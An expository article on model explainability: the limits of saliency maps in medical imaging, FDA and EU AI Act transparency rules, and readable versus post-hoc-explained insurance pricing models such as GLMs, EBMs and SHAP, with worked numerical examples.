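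A network can classify images accurately even when its saliency maps locate findings poorly. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network reached an AUROC of 0.969, but the most highlighted point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. When the 14 by 14 grid is stretched over an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers about 143 by 143 pixels, which is too big to outline a thin tube.

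The study could not establish whether the maps or the networks caused the poor overlap. If a network relies on something outside the lungs, a faithful map will highlight the wrong area and score badly. If the network uses the right area but the map highlights the wrong one, a hospital might reject a good model. Saporta and colleagues conclude that people should not rely on saliency methods to judge whether a model uses the right part of an image.

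Other medical studies have not resolved this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 14 studies. In five, researchers only judged whether the explanations looked plausible, and none of the 14 tested whether explanations affected radiologists' readings or workflow. In one benchmark the review discusses, Grad-CAM's most highlighted point was on the lesion about 41% of the time.

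In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that each saliency map ranked highest and measured the network's prediction score as they kept more of the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for parts chosen at random. The researchers urge caution with this measure because it conflicted with a second measure and with how focused the maps looked.

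Grad-CAM passed the weight test and came closest to the radiologists, but did worse than random selection. These tests measure different qualities, and researchers cannot decide between them because, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out, nobody knows what the correct map is.

### Finding a model that relies on the wrong thing

Saliency maps are more useful for finding faults in a model than for justifying a single diagnosis. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and each hospital's equipment prints its own marker in the corner. Hospital A treats sicker patients, so 400 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 50 at hospital B. A model that predicted pneumonia for every X-ray with hospital A's marker, and for no others, would catch 400 of the 450 cases (89%) and correctly clear 950 of the 1,550 patients without pneumonia (61%). Its AUROC would be 0.75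 without using any information from the lungs.

If many maps highlight the corner, an engineer has good reason to suspect the marker. The next step is to cover the marker and see whether the predictions change. The engineer can also test each hospital's patients separately. The AUROC would be 0.5 at both hospitals, because the model gives everyone at the same hospital the same score. This test reveals the fault even without a map, but not its cause.

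Saliency maps are less helpful when a misleading clue is in the same part of the image as the condition the network should detect. For example, doctors treat some collapsed lungs by inserting a drain into the chest. If many of the training images of collapsed lungs show patients who already have a drain, a network may learn to recognize the drain instead of the collapse. A map that highlights that side of the chest would look sensible even if the network was detecting only the drain.

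### Accuracy or reasons a doctor can check

London (2019) uses the history of medicine to argue for accepting accurate but unexplained models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and some treatments based on plausible theories later failed in trials.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by looking at the explanations themselves. A heat map may show that part of a lung mattered, but not whether the network responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the network relied on the same signs a doctor would. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults and audit a model, but for decisions about individual patients they recommend thorough validation, including tests on data from other places.

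People who want reasons for each diagnosis can reply that validation measures only average accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one patient in 20, and the doctor has to decide whether it is wrong about this one. A reason would help if the doctor could check it. For example, doctors usually consider a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest on a standard X-ray. If a model draws both widths and outputs a ratio of 0.58, a doctor can check the result by measuring them again. But many conditions have no such simple measurement.

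Both sides have a point, because a reason like the heart measurement is worth having, but a heat map rarely provides one. Experiments could test whether heat maps at least help doctors catch a model's mistakes, but the mammography review found none that had done so. Saporta and colleagues warn that misleading maps may even do harm by worsening automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a computer.

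Under US law, software that advises health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it meets several conditions. One of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that a professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so it remains a device however good its explanations are.

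### What regulators accept in place of a full explanation

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on AI titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It defines transparency as clearly communicating "contextually relevant performance and design information" to people in a form they can understand and act on. Under the guidance, manufacturers should describe the general type of model and how they developed it, but the recommended labelling does not include a reason for each output. If a device displays a heat map, the manufacturer should explain what the map means.

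Much of the recommended information concerns performance. The FDA wants results for important subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex and ethnicity, and for different sites and types of equipment, which would expose the model that read hospital markers. An overall figure can hide poor performance in a small group. If a model finds 92% of cases among 900 patients in one group and 72% among 100 in another, it finds 90% overall. The FDA also recommends confidence intervals, which matter most for small groups. With 100 patients, the 72% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

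Manufacturers should state all known limitations too. The FDA gives the example of a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would want to know this when the model suggests that diagnosis. But disclosing a serious risk may not be enough to control it. Printing the 72% on the label would warn doctors about the second group, but the model would still miss more than a quarter of that group's cases. The manufacturer might have to improve the model or restrict its use.

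Where safe use depends on users monitoring the device after installation, the labelling should tell them how. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices, whose outputs can vary. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before these devices go on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

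The 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalizing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version will not be binding, but the FDA does set binding conditions for particular kinds of device. *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (Priority Review, 2026) describes an order on software that analyzes pictures from a camera the patient swallows. The order's special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

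The EU's AI Act contains similar requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text after amendments in July 2026. Article 13 requires providers to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also include results for particular groups "when appropriate", and information that helps explain the output "where applicable".

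Article 14 adds a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing their face with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, and the system's logs must identify them. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The amendments kept this rule, but Joinble's *EU Digital Omnibus* reports that they delayed its start from August 2026 to December 2027.

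The two reviewers do not need to know how the network compared the faces, because they can compare the faces themselves. If each accepted 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1%. In practice, a look-alike who fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the other, so the true figure would be between 1% and 10%. Working separately at least prevents the second reviewer from deferring to the first.

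## How to build a pricing model that can be read directly

Unlike users of image models, insurers that price from tables of customer data can choose a fully readable model. In published comparisons, doing so has usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

### The generalized linear model

A GLM for prices usually has a log link, which means that effects add up on the logarithm of the expected cost:

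log E[Y] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

Y is a customer's claim cost for the year and E[Y] is its expected value. Each x is 1 if the customer has a certain characteristic and 0 if not, and the insurer estimates the coefficients b from past claims. Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

E[Y] = exp(b₀) × exp(b₁x₁) × exp(b₂x₂) × ...

So exp(b₀) is the base pure premium, and exp(b₁) is the relativity for the first characteristic. Suppose the base is $400 and the relativities are 1.5 for young drivers and 1.25 for sports cars. The coefficients are the logarithms of these numbers, 5.991, 0.405 and 0.223. For a young driver with a sports car, they add up to about 6.62, and exp(6.62) is about $750, the same as $400 × 1.5 × 1.25.

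This model assumes that a sports car adds 25% to the cost whoever drives it. If the claims data support a figure of $1,000 for young drivers with sports cars, the actuary can add an interaction term, a variable that is 1 only for customers with both characteristics. Its coefficient is 0.288 and its relativity is 1.333, since $750 × 1.333 = $1,000. The rating table can list it on a separate line ("young driver with sports car: 1.333") or combine the two factors in a grid:

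| | Ordinary car | Sports car |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers | 1.00 ($400) | 1.25 ($500) |
| Young drivers | 1.50 ($600) | 2.50 ($1,000) |

Young drivers now cost 1.5 times as much as others in ordinary cars and twice as much in sports cars.

Leaving out a real interaction can also distort other customers' prices. If the four groups have equal numbers of policies, a Poisson GLM without the interaction term will match the total cost of each row and each column, but not of each cell. Its prices would be $360 and $540 for other drivers and $640 and $960 for young ones. Each price is wrong by $40, but an actuary who checked only the totals for young drivers or for sports cars would find no error.

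Insurers often fit one GLM for claim frequency and another for claim severity. When both use log links, multiplying their relativities gives the relativity for the pure premium. If young drivers have 1.2 times as many claims as the base group and each claim costs 1.25 times as much, their pure premium is 1.5 times as high.

A complete frequency model can be very short. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) gives one with 12 numbers for a Norwegian motor portfolio. The base frequency is exp(−2.40), or 0.09 claims a year. The model multiplies this by 0.47 for customers who agree to drive at most 8,000 kilometres, and by exp(0.54) = 1.72 for women, although EU rules no longer let insurers use gender in their prices. Even this model has an awkward interaction term, which takes 8% off the prediction for two unlike groups: people in the riskiest region with a limit of 16,000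 kilometres or less, and people in safer regions with no limit.

### Bands, penalties and curves

A GLM can use age as a plain number, but then every extra year multiplies the expected cost by the same factor. With a coefficient of −0.02, a 70-year-old would pay 33% less than a 50-year-old. Real claims do not always follow this pattern. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts, 2023) found that predicted claim frequency rose again at older ages in Belgian and French data.

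The simplest remedy is to divide age into bands and give each band its own relativity. Anyone can read the list of relativities, but prices jump between bands. If drivers under 25 have a relativity of 1.5 and everyone else has 1.0, a driver's pure premium falls from $600 to $400 on their 25th birthday. Narrower bands make the jumps smaller but leave fewer claims for estimating each relativity.

Grouping also shortens long lists of categories. In one portfolio, Henckaerts and colleagues reduced 41 makes of car to 11 groups, with Mazda and Jeep forming the riskiest group. The shorter list is easy to read, but an actuary may struggle to say what those two makes have in common apart from their claims.

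With hundreds of postcodes or car models, many levels have too few claims for a reliable estimate. A regularised GLM deals with this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. One common version, the lasso, minimizes:

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ|bⱼ|

The penalty's effect on the relativity for one make of car is easy to calculate if the rest of the Poisson model stays fixed. The make's actual number of claims is moved λ claims towards the expected number, then divided by the expected number. If the gap between actual and expected claims is smaller than λ, the relativity is exactly 1. If λ is 4, a make with ten expected claims and no actual ones gets a relativity of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, where an ordinary GLM would give zero. With only three expected claims and no actual ones, the relativity is 1. A make with 1,000 expected claims and 1,500 actual ones gets 1.496 instead of 1.5, so the penalty has little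 effect on relativities based on plenty of data.

The lasso still produces a table of relativities, but a shorter one, because the insurer can drop every line that equals 1. However, the penalty biases the relativities by design. When two factors carry nearly the same information, such as a car's value and its engine power, the lasso may drop one of them, and which one it drops may change when the insurer refits the model.

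A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the bands with curves:

log E[Y] = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

If f₁ is the curve for age, exp(f₁(30)) is the relativity for a 30-year-old. A reader can look it up on a chart or in a table with a row for each year of age. A GAM can also fit a surface over latitude and longitude, so that a map replaces a list of hundreds of postcodes. The curves become unreliable where there are few customers, such as above age 85, because a handful of claims can bend the end of a curve upwards and the next year's data may reverse the change.

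### Explainable boosting machines and neural additive models

Traditional GAMs usually draw smooth curves. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from small decision trees, which can follow sharp changes more closely. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

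1. Divide each factor into bins, and start with the same prediction for every customer.
2. Take one factor, such as the driver's age, and fit a small tree to the current errors using only that factor.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the factor's curve. Krúpová and colleagues used 2% for claim severity and 0.5% for frequency.
4. Do the same for the next factor, and keep cycling through them until predictions for a held-out sample stop improving.
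5. Rank the possible pairs of factors, and fit the most useful pairs in the same way.

An ordinary GBM also sums many small trees, but one tree may split on age and then on type of car, so nobody can assign its output to either factor alone. In an EBM, each tree uses one factor or one chosen pair, so all the trees for age add up to one curve, with nothing lost. Each pair becomes a heatmap, a grid in which colour shows the size of the effect.

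Krúpová and colleagues warn that a factor's own curve can change when interactions enter the model, because the same predictions can be split between curves and heatmaps in more than one way. The four prices in the grid above are an example. With ordinary cars as the base, the relativity for young drivers is 1.5 and the interaction for young drivers of sports cars is 1.333. With sports cars as the base, the relativity for young drivers is 2.0 and the interaction for young drivers of ordinary cars is 0.75. Every customer pays the same under both descriptions, so a reader needs to look at the curves and the heatmap together.

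A neural additive model has the same structure but uses a small neural network to draw each curve. Nobody can interpret the weights inside these networks, but this isn't necessary for reading the model. If a network's only input is the driver's age, a chart of its output at every age shows everything it can do. An image network can't be charted this way because the chart would need an axis for each of its 150,528 inputs.

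Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapted this design for insurers. They require a pricing model to show exactly what each factor and interaction does, to rank the factors by importance, and to leave out those that matter little. On Belgian motor data, they trained ten versions of the model and dropped four of the 11 factors, including sex and type of use, because their curves were almost flat. They then tested all 21 pairs of the remaining seven factors and kept five. The finished model consists of 12 charts, one for each remaining factor and pair, which an actuary could review in an afternoon.

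### Keeping the curves plausible

Laub and colleagues also want curves to be smooth where appropriate, and to rise or fall steadily where actuaries expect it. In the Belgian data, a bonus-malus score records each driver's claims history, and a worse score should mean more expected claims. An unconstrained curve might dip at one level by chance, and the insurer would then charge some drivers less for having a worse record.

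Laub and colleagues rule out such dips by storing the curve as a row of values and requiring each value to be at least as high as the one before. A penalty would only discourage dips. After every training step, an algorithm replaces values that break the rule with the closest ones that obey it. If three neighbouring levels have values of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 on the log scale, they become 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. EBM software offers a similar constraint, which the insurer can apply during or after fitting.

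For smoothness, Laub and colleagues do use a penalty. They take evenly spaced points along a curve s, a distance h apart, and add up:

|s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁)| ÷ h²

For three points on a straight line, such as 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the numerator of this fraction is zero. If the middle value drops to 0.15, the numerator becomes 0.20. The insurer chooses how heavily to weigh this roughness against accuracy.

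Laub and colleagues tested their model on artificial data with known curves. When the data had little noise, the model smoothed away some real turning points. With more noise, its curves were too jagged. Monotonic constraints can also hide real patterns. If an actuary requires claims to fall as cars get older, the chart will never show a rise, even if worn brakes cause one. Fitting the model once without the constraint would show whether the data contradict it.

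### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Most of these comparisons use deviance, a measure of the distance between predictions and actual claims, calculated on customers the model has not seen. For claim counts, it is usually the Poisson deviance:

D = (2 ÷ n) × Σ[yᵢ log(yᵢ ÷ ŷᵢ) − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is a customer's actual number of claims, ŷᵢ is the predicted number, and the logarithmic term is zero for customers without claims. Lower values are better.

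Krúpová and colleagues compared ten models on French accidental damage cover from 2012 to 2021. Laub and colleagues compared seven on the Belgian data, which cover 163,212 policies, using the negative log-likelihood, a related measure for which lower is also better. The scales differ, so the figures below are comparable only within a column:

| Model | France, claim severity | France, claim frequency | Belgium, claim frequency (× 100) |
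|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.7364 | 0.3339 | 38.03 |
| GAM | 0.7365 | 0.3337 | 38.40 |
| EBM with interactions | 0.7318 | 0.3336 | 38.01 |
| Neural additive model | 0.7447 | 0.3349 | 37.88 |
| GBM | 0.7332 | 0.3338 | 37.98 |

The GBM beat the GLM by 0.4% on French severity, 0.03% on French frequency and 0.13% on the Belgian data. At least one readable model beat the GBM in each column. But the neural additive model came last of these five in France and first in Belgium, where Laub and colleagues had redesigned it and tried 150 combinations of settings. An insurer therefore can't assume that a type of model will keep its rank on new data.

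The French GLM was also unusually good because Krúpová and colleagues took its bands from the curves of an EBM. An ordinary GLM might have trailed further behind. Their significance tests conflict. In one, no model was significantly more accurate than the GLM, and the GLM was significantly better than the GBM, which is hard to reconcile with the GBM's lower deviance. Another test favoured the GBM and the EBM with interactions.

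Other studies have found a clearer advantage for complex models. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) reports that a GBM consistently beat GLMs in both accuracy and measures of commercial value. Holvoet and colleagues tested seven models on motor data from four countries, and a GBM combined with a neural network had the lowest deviance for claim frequency in all four. But in Norway, where the data had only four factors, nearly all the models performed alike, and the researchers concluded that the GLM was sufficient.

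A difference of less than 1% in deviance can matter, because deviance consists mostly of luck that no model can predict. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a claim frequency of 5% and half have 7.5%. At $8,000 a claim, their pure premiums should be $400 and $600. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $500 and has an expected deviance of about 0.3521. Pricing both groups correctly would lower it to 0.3496, an improvement of 0.7%. If a competitor did so, the lower-risk customers would have good reason to leave, and the insurer would lose an average of $100 on each higher-risk customer who stayed.

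On the same scale, distinguishing a claim frequency of 5% from one of 5.5% improves the deviance by about 0.04%, roughly the size of the GBM's advantage on French claim frequency. A gap that small is unlikely to justify giving up a readable model. A gap of 0.5% or more is worth investigating, because it could come from small errors in many prices or large errors in a few.

Holvoet and colleagues looked at commercial value more directly. They sorted customers by the ratio of a new model's price to the old model's. If the customers with the lowest ratios pay half of the premiums under the old prices but account for only 45% of claim costs, the old model is overcharging them, and a competitor could profitably take them. The combination of GBM and neural network did better on this test in Australia, Belgium and France, and the GLM did better in Norway.

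The model that best ranks customers by risk may still get the total wrong. On the Belgian data, the combined model predicted claims of €25.7 million against an actual €26.5 million, while the GLM was within 0.3%. On the French data, the GLM fell about 5% short and the combined model was almost exact. An insurer can correct a total that is too low by raising all prices by the same percentage, but this doesn't correct errors in the ranking.

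### Using a complex model to improve a GLM

An insurer can use a GBM to search for patterns and then write the useful ones into a GLM. Henckaerts and colleagues automated this in a method called maidrr. It first fits the GBM and calculates the average prediction at each level of each factor, known as partial dependence. It then groups levels with similar averages, choosing the number of groups k for each factor to minimize:

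Σ w(z − z̃)² + λ log k

In this formula, z is the average prediction for a level, z̃ is the average for its group, and w is the share of customers at that level. A larger λ produces fewer groups, and a factor with only one group drops out of the model. The method treats the strongest interactions in a similar way. Finally, it fits a GLM to the actual claims, using the groups as rating factors, and tests different values of λ on held-out data.

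Because the last step uses actual claims, the GBM affects prices only through the choice of groups and interactions, and the insurer can discard the GBM afterward. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply here, because the insurer sets prices with the GLM. If the averages misrepresented the GBM, the result might just be a less accurate GLM.

On six motor portfolios, the resulting GLMs had a deviance 0.64% higher on average than the GBMs. The difference ranged from 0.03% in Norway to 1.8% in one of the French portfolios. By the standard above, 1.8% is large, so an insurer should check the difference on its own data.

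Individual predictions can differ much more than the averages suggest. For an invented high-risk Belgian driver, the GBM predicted 0.285 claims a year and the GLM 0.386. At $8,000 a claim, the pure premiums would be about $2,280 and $3,090. Holvoet and colleagues found the reverse for a high-risk French driver, for whom the GLM predicted 0.361 claims and the complex model 0.519. Such drivers are rare, so there may not be enough data to tell which prediction is closer. An actuary should at least look at the customers whose predictions differ most between the two models.

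Holvoet and colleagues also compared GLMs rebuilt in this way with GLMs they had built from GAM curves. The rebuilt GLMs had lower deviance in all three countries tested, by 0.3% in Australia, 0.1% in Belgium and 0.8% in France, but only the French improvement was statistically significant.

Practitioners have reached similar compromises. In the master's thesis *Beyond Generalized Linear Models*, Reil (2024) found that machine learning beat GLMs on a Dutch insurer's car data but, after interviewing people in the industry, recommended using it alongside the GLM. In *Why isn't machine learning more transparent in personal lines pricing?* (Chapman and McNaughton, 2023), two directors of the consultancy WTW suggest restricting a complex algorithm to effects of one, two or three factors. Three-factor effects are harder to display because each one needs a stack of grids.

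### Is a GLM with a hundred terms still readable?

Researchers disagree about whether a GLM with a hundred terms is any easier to understand than a model made of trees. Henckaerts and colleagues write that the complexity of a GLM "is not a concern", because the insurer can always set the model out in tables. Laub and colleagues think that a GLM may stop being interpretable when it has many variables, citing *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020).

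A model with a hundred terms can still be easy to read if the terms are the levels of ten factors with no interactions. To price a customer, a reader looks up ten relativities and multiplies the base rate by all of them. Each relativity is the same for every customer at that level.

Interactions remove this advantage. The rebuilt French GLM has nine, and five of them involve the region. The effect of changing region on the predicted claim frequency therefore depends on the driver's age and bonus-malus score, the car's brand and power, and the area's population density. Listing every combination of factor levels in one table does not help much either. Henckaerts and colleagues' Norwegian model would need 96 rows, but a model with eight factors of eight levels each would need 16.8 million.

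A single small tree is easier to read than a hundred-term GLM, but it predicts less accurately. Henckaerts and colleagues tested trees with at most four levels of splits, which can produce no more than 16 different predictions. The trees' deviance was on average 1.97% higher than the GBM's, a gap about three times as large as the GLM's. The GBM is harder to read because, for the largest French portfolio, it contained 3,216 trees, and the effect of a driver's age could be spread across hundreds of them.

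An insurer that wants a readable GLM should focus more on limiting the number of interactions than the number of terms, especially when several interactions involve the same factor. It can remove interactions one at a time and measure how much accuracy the model loses. If five interactions with region together improve the deviance by only 0.05%, the actuary can drop them and give each region a single relativity again. If they improve it by 0.8% and one interaction accounts for most of that, that interaction probably belongs in the rating table, as a grid that people can read.

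## How to explain a pricing model that cannot be read directly

Nobody can read the effect of a driver's age from a GBM's trees, so actuaries vary the input data and record how the predictions change.

### Deciding what to ask

In *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, Kevin Kuo and Daniel Lupton proposed that actuaries, regulators and representatives of the public agree on a list of questions about pricing models, with examples of good answers and criteria for accepting them. A model would count as interpretable if its explanations were enough to answer the questions on the list. Their sample list has three questions: which factors matter most, how the expected cost changes on average when one factor changes, and how much each characteristic contributes to one policyholder's price.

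Kuo and Lupton tried the questions on a neural network that predicted claim costs from six factors, using 1,707,651 Brazilian motor records from 2012. The make of car mattered most and the driver's sex least. Expected cost fell with the age of the car until about 18 years and then rose, but they traced the rise to a handful of very old cars. For one man aged 18 to 25, his age and sex raised the prediction, while his seven-year-old, domestically built car lowered it to slightly below average. Kuo and Lupton specify what to ask but leave others to write the acceptance criteria, including how accurate an answer has to be.

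A year later, the Society of Actuaries, a US professional body, published a tutorial by Baeder, Brinkmann and Xu (2021), *Interpretable Machine Learning for Insurance*. They fitted a GBM to 529,708 records of term life insurance to predict death rates. The methods work the same way for motor insurance:

| Method | Question | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Which factors matter? | Model, customers, actual claims | One number per factor |
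| Partial dependence | What does a factor do on average? | Model, customers | One curve per factor |
| Accumulated local effects | The same, when factors are correlated | Model, customers | One curve per factor, centred on zero |
| Individual conditional expectation | Does the effect differ between customers? | Model, customers | One curve per customer |
| H-statistic | How strong is an interaction? | Model, customers | One number per pair of factors |
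| SHAP | Why did this customer get this price? | Model, one customer, a reference | One amount per factor |

Only permutation importance uses actual claims. The other methods describe the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are right.

### Which factors matter

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when it loses the information in one column:

1. Calculate the model's error e₀ on customers it has not seen, for example the Poisson deviance.
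2. Shuffle one column, such as the driver's age, so that each customer gets somebody else's age.
3. Calculate the new error e. The importance is the ratio e ÷ e₀ or the difference e − e₀.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the results, and move on to the next column.

In the life insurance model, shuffling the customer's age raised the error on test data by 24%, and no other factor raised it by more than 3%. Baeder and colleagues also overfitted a model on purpose. Shuffling age then raised the error by 39% on the training data but still only 24% on the test data, and a gap like that is a sign of overfitting. As another check, they added columns of random numbers, one of which ranked above gender on the training data but slightly below it on the test data.

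A factor can matter in pricing even if shuffling it raises the deviance only slightly. For example, shuffling a factor that separates two equal groups with claim frequencies of 5% and 7.5% would raise the deviance by only about 1.4%.

The software package *qshap* (2026) is an alternative for GBMs. It divides a model's R², the share of variation the model explains, exactly among the factors. Neither method shows whether a factor raises or lowers the price.

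### What each factor does on average

Partial dependence, which the maidrr method uses to group factor levels, gives every customer the same value of one factor and averages the predictions:

PD(z) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ f(z, other facts about customer i)

Here f is the model and z is the chosen value. Suppose a GBM reproduces the four pure premiums from the rating grid: $400 with neither factor, $600 for a young driver, $500 for a sports car and $1,000 for both. If the four groups are equally large, the average premium is ($600 + $1,000) ÷ 2 = $800 when every driver is set to young and $450 when none is. The ratio is 1.78, but it applies to no customer, because youth multiplies the price by 1.5 in an ordinary car and by 2 in a sports car.

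Averaging over all customers causes a different problem when factors are correlated. To calculate partial dependence at age 20, the insurer sets every customer's age to 20 and leaves the other factors unchanged, so some of these 20-year-olds have been driving for 30 years. Averaging the predictions only for customers who are about 20 avoids these impossible cases, but the resulting curve also includes the effect of their short driving experience.

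Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. For a factor x, the curve is:

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x | x = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest value of the factor up to x. At each value z, the method averages the local effect ∂f/∂x over customers whose actual value is near z, then adds up these averages. Predictions from tree models jump instead of changing smoothly, so in practice the method uses bands. For each customer aged 20 to 25, the actuary runs the model with the age set to 20 and to 25, and subtracts the first prediction from the second. If the average difference is −$100 in this band and −$50 in the next, the curve falls by $150 between 20 and 30. The actuary then subtracts a constant from the curve so that the average effect is zero.

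The method never has to change a customer's age by much, so most of the invented customers are plausible. But the curve depends on the number of bands, and unordered categories need an artificial order. In the life insurance study, the software put the worst of four health classes between the second and the third. It would have even less information for ordering makes of car.

### Where customers differ

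Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same calculation as partial dependence without the final averaging, so each customer has a separate curve. In the example, one curve runs from $400 to $600 and the other from $500 to $1,000. If the curves still have different shapes on a log scale, the model contains an interaction. With thousands of customers, the chart becomes unreadable, so Baeder and colleagues divided customers into ten groups by predicted risk and averaged the curves within each group. The time since a customer bought the policy had a larger effect in the high-risk groups. This suggested an interaction but did not show which other factor was involved.

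Friedman's H-statistic puts a number on the interaction between two factors j and k:

H² = Σ(PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² ÷ Σ PDⱼₖ²

PDⱼₖ is the partial dependence on both factors together, and each PD value in the formula is a difference from the overall average. In the example, the average price is $625, so the four prices differ from it by −225, −25, −125 and +375. Adding the separate effects of youth and car gives −300, +50, −50 and +300, each of which is 75 away from the actual difference. The squares of these gaps add up to 22,500 and the squares of the actual differences to 207,500, so H² is 22,500 ÷ 207,500, or 0.11, which means the interaction accounts for 11% of the variation in prices.

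An actuary should usually calculate H² on the logarithms of the predictions. If the fourth price were $750, a GLM could reproduce the prices with two relativities and no interaction term, but H² would be 0.009 in dollars and zero on the log scale.

### Why one customer got one price

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and a reference value among the factors. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

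For the young driver with a sports car, the reference could be a customer with neither characteristic, who pays $400. The difference to explain is $600, and there are two possible orders:

| Order | Added by youth | Added by the sports car |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, then car | $600 − $400 = $200 | $1,000 − $600 = $400 |
| Car, then youth | $1,000 − $500 = $500 | $500 − $400 = $100 |
| Average | $350 | $250 |

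In general, the SHAP value of factor i in a model with d factors is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S ranges over every set of factors other than i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the factors in S take the customer's own values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before factor i. Ten factors have 1,024 sets, so a program normally calculates the values. For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates exact values quickly.

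GBMs for claims often predict on a log scale, where SHAP values convert into multipliers. Youth multiplies the price by 1.5 in one order and by 2 in the other, and averaging the logarithms gives √(1.5 × 2) ≈ 1.73. The car's multiplier is about 1.44, so the price is $400 × 1.73 × 1.44 ≈ $1,000. Unlike relativities in a GLM without interactions, these multipliers may not apply to other drivers.

One real example in the life insurance study is a 73-year-old woman who did not smoke. Her age had a SHAP value of 1.735, which multiplied her predicted death rate by 5.7, while her health class multiplied it by 0.69 and her gender by 0.80. With the other three factors included, her predicted death rate was 2.4 times the reference value.

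Lundberg and Lee showed that only these values satisfy three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, an absent factor must get nothing, and a factor's value must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes more. But the result holds only once somebody has chosen a reference, and different choices give different answers for the same $1,000:

| Reference | Reference price | Youth | Sports car |
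|---|---|---|---|
| Other driver, ordinary car | $400 | $350 | $250 |
| Young driver, ordinary car | $600 | $0 | $400 |
| Other driver, sports car | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| All four groups equally | $625 | $212.50 | $162.50 |

All four rows are correct. Compared with another young driver, this customer pays more only because of the car. An insurer that reports SHAP values should therefore report the reference too.

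SHAP values also do not show what a customer could save. With the first reference, the sports car accounts for $250, but replacing it with an ordinary car would lower the price by $400. So an explanation for a policyholder needs more than a list of SHAP values.

Insurance researchers quickly adopted SHAP. *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (2020) used SHAP values from a GBM to express each reason for a group's price in dollars per member per month. *mSHAP* (2021) extended the method to prices that multiply a frequency model by a severity model. The two models' SHAP values can be added on the log scale, but explaining the price in dollars requires this extension.

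### Customers who cannot exist

Suppose half of an insurer's customers are 20 years old with two years of driving experience, and the other half are 50 with 30 years. The GBM predicts $600 for the younger group. It might predict $1,200 for a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience, and no claim could test that prediction because no such customer exists. Partial dependence at age 20 would then be the average of the two predictions, $900, which no 20-year-old pays. Permutation importance, ICE curves and the H-statistic also use invented customers of this kind.

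An actuary can look for this problem by tabulating the correlations between factors and counting how many of the invented customers resemble nobody in the data. If the partial dependence and ALE curves differ, the actuary should distrust the partial dependence curve where there are few customers. The actuary can also refit the model without one of the correlated factors. When Baeder and colleagues added the customer's age at purchase, which had a correlation of 0.94 with current age, the larger model generally predicted worse than the original where the two differed most, so there was little reason to keep the extra factor.

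Their summary is too optimistic in saying that SHAP values avoid the problems of correlation. The usual calculation fills in missing facts from reference customers as if the factors were independent, so it can give a 20-year-old 30 years of driving experience. Lundberg and Lee present independence as a simplifying assumption, and *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, mentions it among the method's limits.

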